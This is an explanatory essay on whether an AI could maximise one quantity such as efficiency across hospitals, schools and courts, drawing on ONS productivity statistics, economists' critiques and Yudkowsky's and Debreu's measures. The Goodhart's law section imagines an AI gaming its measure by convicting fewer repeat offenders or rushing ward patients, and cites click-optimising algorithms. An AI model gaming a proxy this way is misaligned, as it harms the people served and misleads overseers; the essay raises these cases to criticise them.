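# Whether an AI could maximise one quantity, such as efficiency, across all human domains

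## What maximising one quantity everywhere would require

Efficiency is the ratio of what an activity produces to what it uses, such as patients treated per pound or cases closed per judge. Governments commonly speak of maximising it. A US executive order of January 2025, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), set out to modernise federal technology "to maximize governmental efficiency and productivity". In *Public services productivity* (2025), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) wrote of the need for public services to "maximise the delivery of outcomes and outputs per input". Some people make the bolder claim that a sufficiently advanced AI will, or at least should, maximise efficiency everywhere, in medicine and schooling as much as in factories.

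To maximise a quantity is to choose, from all possible actions, the one that gives it the largest value. Doing this across all human domains requires a single quantity that applies in every field of activity with its own aims and results, such as medicine, law or farming. Suppose a city council puts an AI in charge of its hospitals, schools and courts and instructs it to make them as efficient as possible. The instruction leaves out what a court produces and how much delay in the courts the city would accept for shorter hospital queues. To optimise, the AI needs both answers, from the council or from somewhere else.

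### The vocabulary

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an optimiser tries to make that number as large as possible. For the city, it might be the sum of operations completed, pupils who pass their exams and cases closed. The result is a single number (a scalar), such as 412, rather than a list of numbers (a vector), such as 200 operations, 150 passes and 62 closed cases.

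A preference ordering ranks options without using numbers. For example, a council might prefer plan A to plan B, and plan B to plan C. A utility function represents that ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, so A, B and C might get 3, 2 and 1.

A state of affairs is Pareto optimal when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If the courts could use a room that the hospital leaves empty, without making any patient worse off, the city's use of space is not Pareto optimal. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that social scientists could not measure pleasure accurately and should use only rankings. His test fits that restriction because it needs only each person's own ranking of outcomes.

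What we can conclude from a number depends on its scale type. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. On an interval scale, such as Centigrade temperature, differences matter too, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one object is twice as long as another.

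Efficiency is usually a ratio, so it depends on where the scale's zero is set. Suppose one school has an average exam mark of 60 and spends £6,000 a pupil, while another has an average of 45 and spends £4,000. The cheaper school looks more efficient, with 11.25 marks per thousand pounds against 10. But an exam's zero is arbitrary. Subtracting 30 from every mark, which an interval scale allows, puts the more expensive school ahead by 5 to 3.75, even though the pupils' knowledge hasn't changed.

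### Why AI systems have objectives at all

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. People define an objective, and the machine finds the actions expected to achieve it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means, not ends, through Daniel Bernoulli's notion of utility in 1738 to the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, its founders needed an account of intelligence, and this one prevailed. A planning program searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal using the least time, money or other resource. A reinforcement learning system searches for the behaviour with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually giving later rewards less weight. Control theorists, statisticians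 and economists work the same way.

Machine learning adjusts a model's internal settings step by step to raise or lower some function. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the algorithm needs this function in explicit mathematical form and cannot use an intention that exists only in a developer's head. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the methods researchers devised to teach machines human values, trains a model of people's ratings and then optimises against it. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), even this method assumes that human preferences fit a single objective with lasting authority.

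Russell's textbook describes its standard of rationality as "mathematically well defined and completely general", a phrase that *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes. The standard is general because it doesn't specify the objective. The same article gives the example of a self-driving car, where the theory of rational choice doesn't determine whether fuel efficiency is part of the objective. Russell thinks the standard model is unworkable outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He would have machines start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would still maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, and he lists as an open problem how it should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

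### Condition 1: an output and an input in every domain

British statisticians have already had to do much of what the city's AI would have to do. ONS's *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (August 2026) gives a single productivity figure for all public services, which rose by 0.9% in 2025 and was 2.5% below its 2019 level. The way ONS calculates this figure shows what people assume when they claim that an AI could maximise one quantity across all human domains.

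For healthcare, ONS counts activities such as treatments, outpatient appointments, ambulance attendances and consultations with family doctors. For schools, it counts pupils, adjusted for attendance. For criminal courts, the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) chose completed cases, and divided cases in the Crown Court, which hears the serious ones, into ten categories by type of hearing and plea.

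Counting the wrong thing can make an improvement look like a decline. When the government merged six welfare benefits into Universal Credit, a claimant who had needed several case files now needed one. If ONS had kept counting files, the review found, the merger could have looked like a fall in productivity of up to 86%, although its purpose was to cut duplicated work. ONS dropped the count in 2018 and assumed instead that output equals input, which meant its figures could not show any change in productivity. For defence, which took 9.0% of government spending in 2021, the UK Statistics Authority still wants research into what the output is.

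### Condition 2: a ranking of all outcomes

The AI must also be able to rank outcomes that are better in one domain and worse in another. Suppose it can move money so that patients wait three weeks less for surgery and defendants wait two months longer for trial. Pareto's test cannot rank these two outcomes, because some people lose, and hardly any large change to a city's budget leaves every resident at least as well off.

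Decision theorists require a ranking to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the doubt about completeness with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

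Whether the city has a complete ranking depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices. On that view the ranking is automatically complete, since the council must pass some budget every year and so reveals a preference each time. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that one thing is better than another, and a council can pass a budget without making such a judgment about reading and old age.

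### Condition 3: a common scale across domains and people

With a finite set of options, a complete and transitive ranking is enough for a utility function, but only an ordinal one. (With infinitely many options even that can fail. A council that put the smallest gain in lives saved ahead of any gain in anything else, where both can vary continuously, would have a ranking that no assignment of ordinary numbers reproduces.)

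Ranking outcomes is not enough for an AI whose plans have uncertain results, because it has to average over those results. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one plan leads with equal chances to outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first plan looks better. But if the numbers show only order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second plan would then look better, with an average of 5. To compare risky plans, the AI needs at least an interval scale, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences supply one.

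For the city, the simplest common scale is a weighted sum:

total = (weight × hospital output) + (weight × school output) + (weight × court output)

Combining different outputs into one total requires a weight for each. In a market, prices can serve as the weights. Public services mostly have no prices, so statisticians weight each service by its cost. The UK Statistics Authority keeps this method but concedes that cost weights "are not a strong metric". Health took 41.5% of British government spending in 2021, education 15.8%, and public order and safety, which includes the courts, prisons and fire service, 3.1%. With weights in those proportions, a 1% rise in healthcare output raises the total about thirteen times as much as a 1% rise in the output of public order and safety. An AI maximising the total would therefore strongly favour improving hospitals over courts, simply because hospitals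 already cost more.

The total can also hide large differences between services. Slides by an ONS economist on the website of the Association for Public Service Excellence put productivity across all services in 2024 at 4.1% below its 2019 level, which ONS has since revised to 3.4%. Within that total, productivity was down by 20.8% in public order and safety and up by 18.1% in social security administration.

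For services with several outcomes, such as schools that both award qualifications and prepare pupils to be citizens, the review says weights could also come from prices, the time people spend on each activity, votes or surveys, legislators' decisions, or the value of a year of wellbeing. It suggests that the legal purposes of sentencing might supply weights for the courts. These methods may produce different weights, and choosing among them is not a measurement.

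Comparing people raises the same difficulty as comparing domains. Two residents may rank every option identically and accept the same gambles, even though one is delighted with the best option and the other considers it only the least bad. Their utility functions do not show this difference, so adding them together requires a further assumption about how one person's units compare with another's.

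### Condition 4: a maximum that exists and that a search can find

A finite list of plans with a complete and transitive ranking always has at least one plan at the top, but a ratio over a continuous range may have no maximum. Suppose the courts' output is proportional to the square root of their budget, so that four times the money closes twice as many cases. Output per pound is then proportional to one divided by the square root of the budget. It rises without limit as the budget shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero, so no budget maximises it. The council can avoid this by fixing the budget or setting a minimum number of cases, but that decision, rather than efficiency, then determines how large the courts will be.

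Even where a maximum exists, finding it can be hard. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion possible plans. Maier and colleagues divide the gap between a trained model and the best conceivable one into three errors: the model's form cannot express the ideal solution, the data are only a sample of the world, and the search stops early. In practice, none of these errors is ever quite zero. Maximising a quantity in a real system therefore means pushing it high, which may be good enough for a city.

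### Condition 5: a measurement that holds up under pressure

The AI will optimise what it can measure, so the measure has to keep tracking the intended quantity as the AI optimises it. The figures for British courts show how a measure can stop doing so even when nobody is trying to raise it. Statisticians adjust the number of cases for quality, giving equal weight to how quickly cases finish and how often offenders re-offend. The re-offending data, however, record re-convictions. When courts cut back during the pandemic, they convicted fewer people, and the UK Statistics Authority explains that the Office for National Statistics had to suspend that part of the adjustment. Otherwise, the figures could have shown a fall in re-offending only because the courts had tried fewer people.

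An AI that ran the courts to maximise such a measure could gain by convicting fewer repeat offenders, as long as it kept other cases moving. It could also gain in hospitals, because the ONS figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out changes in quality, so a ward that rushed more patients through would show more output. These are examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measurable proxy for what people want stops tracking it once they make the proxy a target.

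### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that AI will maximise efficiency everywhere may mean that such a quantity can be defined, that it can be measured, or that an advanced AI would end up maximising one number regardless of what anyone defined or measured. Different people make these three claims, and they use different arguments.

There are four main views on whether a single quantity can be defined across all domains. Some hold that efficiency is always efficiency at something, so a city can define its quantity only after it has decided, on other grounds, what hospitals, schools and courts are for. Many economists think they can score a whole economy by expressing gains and losses in a common unit, usually money, and adding them up. Decision theorists who follow von Neumann and Morgenstern think a single number can be defined for any agent with coherent preferences,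 but that number records whatever the agent prefers and may have nothing to do with efficiency. Other philosophers think no single quantity can be defined, because some values share no scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this view to AI and argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that human values have no common measure.

Economists have the most developed measures, such as prices and national accounts. The doubts come from researchers who study Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues accept that developers can write down a proxy for what they want, but argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising it further will start to do harm.

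The prediction about advanced AI rests on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will do worse by its own standards, so capable agents should come to maximise it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, arguing that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory. Settling this dispute would not solve the city's problem. An AI could maximise a single number with perfect consistency, and the number could still be a bad one. Russell, for example, describes social media algorithms that optimise for clicks and, in doing so, learn to make their users more predictable. And if advanced AI systems turn out not to maximise any particular quantity, the council might still be able to define a total for its hospitals, schools and courts, and use it to compare next year's budgets.

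## The view that efficiency is a ratio and needs a goal from outside it

Several economists have argued that efficiency always depends on a goal, because it only compares what people want with what they give up to get it. They start with machines, where efficiency looks most like a physical fact.

### Energy and useful work

Paul Heyne, an economist at the University of Washington, set out the argument in an entry on efficiency for Econlib, an online library of economics. Because energy is conserved, the ratio of a machine's total energy output to its input is always one, which would make every machine perfectly efficient. An engineer who rates one machine as more efficient than another is counting only the useful work as output. Deciding which work is useful is a value judgement that can't be made by measuring the machine alone.

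According to Energy Education, a coal-fired power plant turns about 35 of every 100 joules of heat from its coal into electricity. The other 65 warm the air or a river, so engineers call the plant 35% efficient. If the town next door laid pipes and heated its homes with 40 of those 65 joules, the plant's efficiency would rise to 75%, though it would burn the same coal in the same boiler. In July, when nobody wants heating, it would drop back to 35%.

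A physicist could object that some forms of energy can do more work than others. Electricity can drive a motor or heat a room, while lukewarm water can do hardly any work, and the second law of thermodynamics limits how much work any engine can get from heat. An engineer can therefore compare a power plant with the best one physics allows without knowing what the town wants from it, so Heyne overstates his case when he calls "technical efficiency" meaningless. But the engineer has still chosen to value the capacity to do work, and a householder in winter may only need warm water.

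Something similar is true of goods. If one bakery makes the same bread as another with less flour and less labour, it is less wasteful whatever flour and labour cost. The economist Gérard Debreu built a measure of waste for whole economies on comparisons of this kind. But someone must first list the inputs and outputs that matter, and the neighbours may want smoke to be included. The comparison also can't rank two bakeries if one uses less flour but more labour.

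In *The Ethics of Competition*, the economist Frank Knight (1923) applied the point to whole societies. He rejected an idea he attributed to Thorstein Veblen, that technicians rather than financiers should control industry, because technicians can't say how much each field should get (quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek). Military experts would spend everything on the army and navy, while doctors could spend all of it and more on health. Different kinds of goods can be added together only in units of value, he argues, so "mechanical or technical efficiency is a meaningless combination of words". If a city gave its hospitals, schools and courts an expert AI each, and each AI maximised its own service's output, all three would ask for the whole budget.

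Knight did not think economists could supply the goal. In *Laissez Faire* (1967), he described economics as an instrumental science that takes people's ends as "given" and leaves judging them to ethics and aesthetics. A Cafe Hayek post of June 2026 uses this to answer critics who say that economists care only about efficiency. It explains that economists use "consumption" to mean the fulfilment of people's ends, whatever they are. On this account, someone who prefers long lunches to a higher salary is not rejecting efficiency, because people can pursue long lunches efficiently too.

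### Whose goals count

If efficiency depends on what people value, someone has to decide whose values count. For Heyne, that depends on what people will pay, so land is used most efficiently when the person who would pay most for it controls it. In the 1930s, hunters shot hawks on a mountain in Pennsylvania because people regarded the birds as vermin that ate chickens. A small group who valued hawks bought the mountain and made it a sanctuary, and in Heyne's terms their winning bid showed that this was the efficient use. But nobody owns the air over a city or bids for space on its streets. Heyne concludes that we have no workable way to judge whether commuting is efficient, because we can't tell whether Jack values clean air more than Jill values a quick journey.

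Bids depend on what people can afford as well as on what they want. Critics give the example of a wealthy dowager who outbids the mother of an undernourished baby for scarce milk to wash her diamonds in. Heyne finds the example strained, since markets almost always supply milk to both, but he agrees that economic efficiency "is not the highest good in life". This concession is harmless for an economist whose advice a government may ignore, but more awkward for anyone who wants an AI to maximise economic efficiency everywhere, because an AI with that as its only objective would treat it as the highest good.

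Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, thought that money could not settle the matter either, because people's goals conflict. In *The Myth of Efficiency* (1979), he gives the example of people who might want the government to make everyone live in identical conditions and wear the same shapeless blue garment. They would want the programme carried out efficiently, while everyone who dreaded it would hope for as much inefficiency as possible. Since one side would count the result as a product and the other as a loss, Rothbard calls any sum of the two meaningless. The same conflict arises when a city reports that its courts have become more productive, because some residents want longer prison sentences and others want shorter ones.

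Conflict alone does not prove this, because a rise in rent is a gain to the landlord and a loss to the tenant, and anyone can add the two in pounds. Rothbard therefore relies on a stronger premise, that costs exist only in the mind of the person who bears them, so nobody can measure them or compare them between people. For example, rescuing a drowning man may cost a strong swimmer a great deal if the man is an old enemy. Only the swimmer knows how much, so a court could be wrong to suppose that the cost was almost nothing.

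Rothbard even denies that one person acting alone can be efficient, because that would take perfect knowledge of the future and because people's goals change as they learn. The demand for perfect knowledge is too strict. A doctor who orders the best test in light of what she knows has wasted nothing, even if the result is useless. Rothbard's point about changing goals is harder to dismiss. An AI that spends ten years making schools better at one exam may finish after parents have stopped caring about it. He concludes that ethics has to come first and that efficiency can never be the basis for it.

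### "Equity versus efficiency"

People who set efficiency against fairness treat efficiency as a goal in its own right. *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff*, a chapter in a book called *Economic Ideas You Should Forget*, gives the usual argument that markets maximise national income. On this view, taxing the rich to help the poor makes the shares more equal but weakens the incentive to work, so there is less to share. Health researchers borrowed the idea, and in 2000 the World Health Organization wrote that equity and efficiency "can easily be in conflict".

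Reidpath, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2012), in *The fallacy of the equity-efficiency trade off*, argue that it is meaningless to ask whether equity or efficiency matters more. Efficiency is a relation between inputs and outputs, so it can't be one of the outputs. A health system may aim at longer lives, a fair distribution of health, or some balance of the two. The trade-off is between these aims, and the system can be more or less efficient at producing whichever mix people choose. The British economist Julian Le Grand had also argued that efficiency takes its meaning from a society's primary aims, of which fairness may be one. Yet a 2001 article on the National Health Service that he wrote with Sassi and Archard, *Equity versus efficiency*, still refers to "a conflict between the goals of equity and efficiency".

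A city might have to choose between spending £1 million on clinics in a rich district, where it would add 100 years of life, and in a poor district, where it would add 80. If the council wants to add as many years as possible, the rich district is the more efficient choice. If it decides that a year of life in the poor district should count one and a half times, the same clinics and patients give totals of 100 and 120, and the poor district becomes the more efficient choice.

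The old phrase about a tradeoff between efficiency and equity has some merit. As Reidpath and colleagues note, the economist Arthur Okun, who wrote of the "big tradeoff" in 1975, meant market efficiency in a narrow sense. Total income is a real outcome, and it may well shrink as shares become more equal, so a choice between the two would remain whatever we called it. Reidpath and colleagues worry that people who set efficiency against equity in health care turn total health gain into the "real goal" without defending it. A council that told its AI to maximise efficiency could do the same by accident. Reidpath and colleagues want researchers to build a combined measure of health and fairness, which health systems would then pursue as efficiently as they can, but they found hardly any research on what balance people want.

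### When the ratio itself is the objective

Even after a council has agreed on what counts as a unit of output, efficiency can be the wrong thing to maximise. Suppose project A turns 1 hour of work into 10 units and project B turns 100 hours into 500 units. An AI that maximises units per hour picks A, which yields 10 an hour, over B, which yields 5, and so produces 490 fewer units. It would also choose A alone over doing both projects, because together they produce 510 units in 101 hours, or about 5.05 an hour.

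Whether this is a mistake depends on what people could do with the hours. If they could repeat A a hundred times, they would get 1,000 units, and A would deserve its higher rating. If A can be done only once and the other 99 hours would go to waste, B is far better. B is better as long as those 99 hours would produce less than 490 units elsewhere, or about 4.95 units an hour. So the AI needs to know what an hour is worth in its next best use, which it cannot learn from the two ratios.

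Reidpath and colleagues illustrate the general case with a curve on which a health system that receives more money produces more health, but less per pound. They also draw crossing curves for two policies, one more efficient on a small budget and the other on a large one, so nobody can say which policy is more efficient until someone sets the budget. The courts whose output per pound rose without limit as their funding shrank are an extreme example of how efficiency depends on the budget.

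Fixing the input removes the difficulty. If the council has exactly 100 hours and no other use for them, the plan with the most output per hour also has the most output. But then the AI is maximising output, and "efficient" only describes how well it does so.

### Ellul's claim that efficiency has become the goal

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant thinker, agreed that efficiency belongs to means, but complained that modern societies had forgotten this. The historian Jennifer Karns Alexander (2024) collects his main statements in *Ellul and the post-efficiency landscape of AI*. In 1948 he wrote that "everything has become means" and that whatever succeeds is thereby justified. In *The Technological Society*, he called efficiency "the fixed end of technique", where technique covers any rational, measurable method. He thought that planning for efficiency was pushing aside moral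 judgment in work, government, family life, traffic, public health and even recreation. Wha-Chul Son, whom Alexander quotes, summarises Ellul's thesis as the claim that efficiency is the only criterion in all decisions in a technological society.

If Ellul was right, Heyne's argument is sound but has little effect on what people do. Managers who have no agreed purpose for a hospital will not look for one. They will improve whatever ratio they already have, and an AI could help them do it faster. But Ellul's thesis is too strong as a description of every field. Courts still hear appeals, though judges could use that time to close other cases, and people still cook for their friends when a delivery would be quicker.

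Ellul also used "efficiency" for several things at once. In the 1948 passage he switches from "effective" to "efficiency" within a sentence, although a method can be effective and hugely wasteful. Alexander's history of the concept helps explain how its meaning became so broad. The energy laws of the mid-nineteenth century gave efficiency a general mathematical form, as a ratio for heat engines. People soon applied the term beyond machines, and by the start of the twenty-first century they were using it for good work, good design, good management, the elimination of waste, and control. So hospitals that want shorter stays, schools that want more exam passes and police forces that want tighter control may all be pursuing "efficiency" in Ellul's sense without all increasing the same quantity.

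Alexander applies this to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It saves its users time but uses enormous amounts of electricity and water. Most of the gains that companies report are on single tasks. Whether the technology is efficient depends on whether one measures the time it saves or the electricity it uses.

Others think much more highly of efficiency than Ellul did. In *The Origins of Efficiency*, Brian Potter credits it with the abundance of modern life, according to *The Long March of Process* (2026), a review from the Foundation for American Innovation. The review's examples include antibiotics, fertiliser and the power grid. In these cases, people largely agreed on what they wanted more of, so producers could focus on making it cheaply.

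### Yudkowsky's measure for every domain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of its dangers, made a careful attempt to define efficiency across all domains. In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

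Yudkowsky had explained how to measure the optimisation part a day earlier, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. The score, in bits, is

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

If there are 1,024 possible timetables for a city's courts and an AI finds the fourth best, four timetables, including the AI's choice, are at least as good as that choice. Its score is log₂(1024/4) = 8 bits, so a timetable picked at random has a 1 in 256 chance of doing as well. Each additional bit halves the proportion of timetables that are at least as good as the AI's choice. If some outcomes would be more likely than others without the AI, the calculation uses those probabilities instead of a simple count.

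The formula uses only ranks, so it works equally well for chess, surgery and law, but somebody has to supply the ranking. If the city reverses its preferences and wants its courts as slow as possible, the same timetable's score falls to log₂(1024/1021), or about 0.004 bits, because 1,021 of the 1,024 timetables, including this one, are now at least as good.

Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation needs a preference is similar to Heyne's argument about engines. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, but the second law of thermodynamics requires that disorder to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The system as a whole gains no order, so there is a gain only for someone who cares about the switch and not about the photon. He argues that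 optimisation would be impossible for an agent whose preferences did not divide the world in this way.

Ranks leave out how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of three outcomes. The agent's score is the same whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, though it should be higher in the first case. A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), shows that this can favour the wrong action. If three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default, an action that guarantees the 3 scores about 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of 0 or 4 scores about 0.79 bits, because getting at least 4 is less likely by default than getting at least 3. An AI maximising bits would choose the second action, even though it is worth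 only 2 on average.

The obvious repair is to use utilities instead of ranks. But utilities form only an interval scale, so a good score should stay the same when someone adds a constant to every utility or doubles them all. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries counting each utility from the worst outcome upwards, and then asking what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With four equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one supplies half the total, so achieving it scores 1 bit. But add a fifth outcome, worth −1,000, that has no chance of happening, and the score becomes almost 2 bits. (The review has the score falling towards zero in such cases. Its own formula makes the score rise towards Yudkowsky's original figure, but an impossible event should not change it in either direction.)

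John Wentworth's proposal, which the same review examines, converts a utility function into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the number of bits needed to describe the world. One extra bit then equals one extra unit of utility. Doubling every utility doubles the supposed amount of optimisation, although the agent's preferences do not change.

A proof in *Optimisation Measures* helps to explain these failures. It starts from six reasonable requirements. The score should vary smoothly, not depend on the utility function's unit or its zero, be zero when expected utility hasn't changed, and rise when expected utility rises. A random mixture of two actions should also score the average of their scores. Any measure that meets all six is expected utility, with its zero at the default and some choice of unit. Scott Garrabrant's alternative drops the averaging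 requirement and scores an action by the smallest change to the default probabilities that would have done at least as well. Alex Altair's measure divides the gain in expected utility by the starting level, so, like exam marks per pound, it changes when the zero moves.

These measures all begin with somebody's preferences, but *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gives one that does not. It equates the power of an intelligence with the mutual information between its possible actions now and the future states of the world, which is roughly how much an observer could learn about the future by finding out what the agent chose to do. This measure doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so an arsonist and a fire brigade could both score highly.

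To account for the word "efficient" in his definition, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, so that evolution, which needed billions of years of trial and error, would not look as clever as an engineer. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that simply dividing makes little sense. He wrote that economists would describe output as a function of several inputs and study how it changes as each one varies.

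Yudkowsky conceded in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that his division was "handwaving". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the 80-bit mind is probably much better designed. Rough arithmetic supports this. At one guess per operation, blind guessing would reach about 40 bits in a trillion operations, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. Reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion times as many operations.

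A reader of that post doubted that bits track difficulty. A few lines of code can write ten million identical binary digits, yet the result scores 9,999,999 bits because only two such strings exist. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores less, because many strings would qualify. Yudkowsky answered that the identical digits look easy only to someone who has already thought of the short program. This fairly defends bits as a measure of how rare a result is, but bits still don't measure the effort of producing it. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another when it does better with the same resources, and many pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

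Market prices would put different kinds of inputs and outputs on one scale, but Yudkowsky replied that using them leaves valuation to hedge funds and other traders, who need their own way to work out what things are worth. An AI running a city's services would also need its own way to do this.

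## The view that a whole economy's efficiency can be given one number

Market prices let economists add up different goods, such as loaves and coats, but actual prices also reflect monopolies, taxes and unpriced pollution. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) showed how to score a whole economy's efficiency without relying on those prices. He wanted to measure the "dead loss" of an economy that is not Pareto optimal.

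### Debreu's coefficient

Debreu used resources to measure the loss. He asked what fraction of the existing resources would be enough to keep everyone as well off as they are now. He did not use the more obvious measure, how far people's satisfaction falls short of what it could be, because he saw no meaningful distance between levels of satisfaction when utility numbers may show only the order of a person's preferences.

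Suppose an economy has 100 hours of labour. Ana, who wants only bread, has 30 loaves, and Ben, who wants only coats, has 20 coats. With the best available methods, a loaf takes 1 hour and a coat takes 2.5 hours. Keeping both as well off as they are would therefore take 30 + 50 = 80 hours. The coefficient is 80/100, or 0.8, and the economy wastes a fifth of its labour.

The economist Thijs ten Raa (2003), in *Debreu's Coefficient of Resource Utilization, the Solow Residual, and TFP*, restates the definition in modern notation. Let xᵢ⁰ be what person i consumes now and z⁰ the resources that the economy has. Y is the set of everything producers could do, written as net inputs, so that outputs count as negative. Debreu's "better set" is then

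B = {all totals Σxᵢ in which each person i likes xᵢ at least as much as xᵢ⁰} + Y

The set B contains every collection of resources that could keep everyone at least as well off as now. If z⁰ is the economy's actual resources, the coefficient ρ is the smallest fraction for which ρz⁰ still belongs to B. If we list loaves, coats and hours in that order, Ana and Ben together consume (30, 20, 0), and the best way to produce this has net inputs of (−30, −20, 80), where negative numbers are outputs. Adding the two gives the resources needed, (0, 0, 80). The economy has (0, 0, 100), so ρ is 0.8.

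When an economy uses several resources, someone has to weigh an hour saved against a kilo of wool saved. Debreu did this with prices that follow from the economy's resources, technology and preferences. A collection of resources in B is minimal if B contains nothing smaller. Each minimal collection has prices at which nothing else in B is cheaper. For each one, Debreu divided the collection's value at those prices by the value of the economy's actual resources at the same prices. He then took the highest of these ratios.

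He proved that this highest ratio is ρ. At the prices that belong to a minimal collection z, z is the cheapest collection in B. Since ρz⁰ is also in B, it costs at least as much as z, so the ratio for z can't exceed ρ. The collection ρz⁰ itself reaches that ratio, so ρ can be calculated without the prices. For Ana and Ben, the prices would be 1 for an hour, 1 for a loaf and 2.5 for a coat.

The coefficient can be 1 even when resources are wasted, because it falls below 1 only when everyone could gain at once. Suppose each coat also takes 2 kilos of wool and the economy has exactly 40 kilos. Ben's 20 coats need all of it, so no smaller fraction of the resources would be enough, and the coefficient is 1. Yet bakers could use 20 wasted hours to make Ana 20 more loaves. Debreu thought every resource could have a positive price, which would rule out such cases, but ten Raa gives a counterexample.

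Debreu's number covers three kinds of waste: idle resources, poor production methods, and faulty economic organisation, such as monopolies or tariffs that leave people with the wrong goods. Any of them could explain the 0.8 in the original example. Twenty hours of labour might go unused, or bakers might spend 50 hours on loaves that need only 30. Or producers might use all 100 hours well, making 30 loaves and 28 coats, but 8 of the coats might go to Ana, who has no use for them.

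### What the coefficient leaves open

If Ana gets 100 loaves and Ben gets nothing, the coefficient is 1, because no smaller amount of labour could keep Ana supplied with 100 loaves. If Ana gets 50 loaves and Ben keeps his 20 coats, it is also 1. The coefficient measures waste, so it is 1 for every Pareto optimal state. An AI that maximised it would rank these two outcomes equally, and would rank even the one that leaves Ben with nothing above the present economy, which scores 0.8.

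*When Do Markets Work?* (2026), which applies the coefficient to networks of markets, describes it in terms of a planner who gives each person a weight and adds up their weighted utilities. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the resources with which the planner could match today's total, whatever the weights. Debreu avoided choosing weights by requiring the answer to hold for all of them, but a choice between Ana and Ben depends on the weights.

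Debreu suggested reading the coefficient as a percentage of national income, so that Ana and Ben's economy would be losing 20%. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) warns that this can mislead when people face many possible futures, such as good and bad harvests, and consume different amounts in each. The coefficient may then show a large loss even when changing total consumption could do little to make people better off.

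### A version for national accounts

Calculating Debreu's coefficient requires knowing what every person consumes and what each would accept instead. Ten Raa calls this "prohibitive" and offers a version that needs only the economy's total consumption. He assumes that having more of a good never makes a person worse off, and asks what resources would keep everyone as well off as they are now, whatever their other preferences. To guarantee this, the economy must produce at least as much of every good as people consume now.

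This amounts to assuming that people want goods only in the proportions in which they now consume them, like left and right shoes, so nobody could gain from a swap. In the economy where Ana has 8 unwanted coats, Debreu's coefficient is 0.8, but ten Raa's is 1, because producing 30 loaves and 28 coats takes all 100 hours. Ten Raa's coefficient can never be lower than Debreu's, so it understates waste. In one of his diagrams, half the resources would satisfy everyone, but producing the same totals would take two-thirds.

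Ten Raa's version is much easier to calculate. If there are constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs, the economy could multiply everyone's consumption by a factor of 1 divided by his coefficient. When Ana and Ben's economy leaves 20 hours idle, that factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25, enough for 37.5 loaves and 25 coats. For a real country, a computer can find the factor from tables of what each industry uses and makes and how much labour and capital the country has. Ten Raa did this for Canada and divided the inefficiency into losses in production, allocation and trade.

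A government could use such a figure to see whether the economy was wasting more than last year. The government would still need another way to decide who should benefit from reducing the waste.

### Adding up gains and losses in money

Economists usually compare policies by adding up gains and losses in money. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. John Hicks added a related test, which a policy passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. Economists call a policy "Kaldor–Hicks efficient" if it passes.

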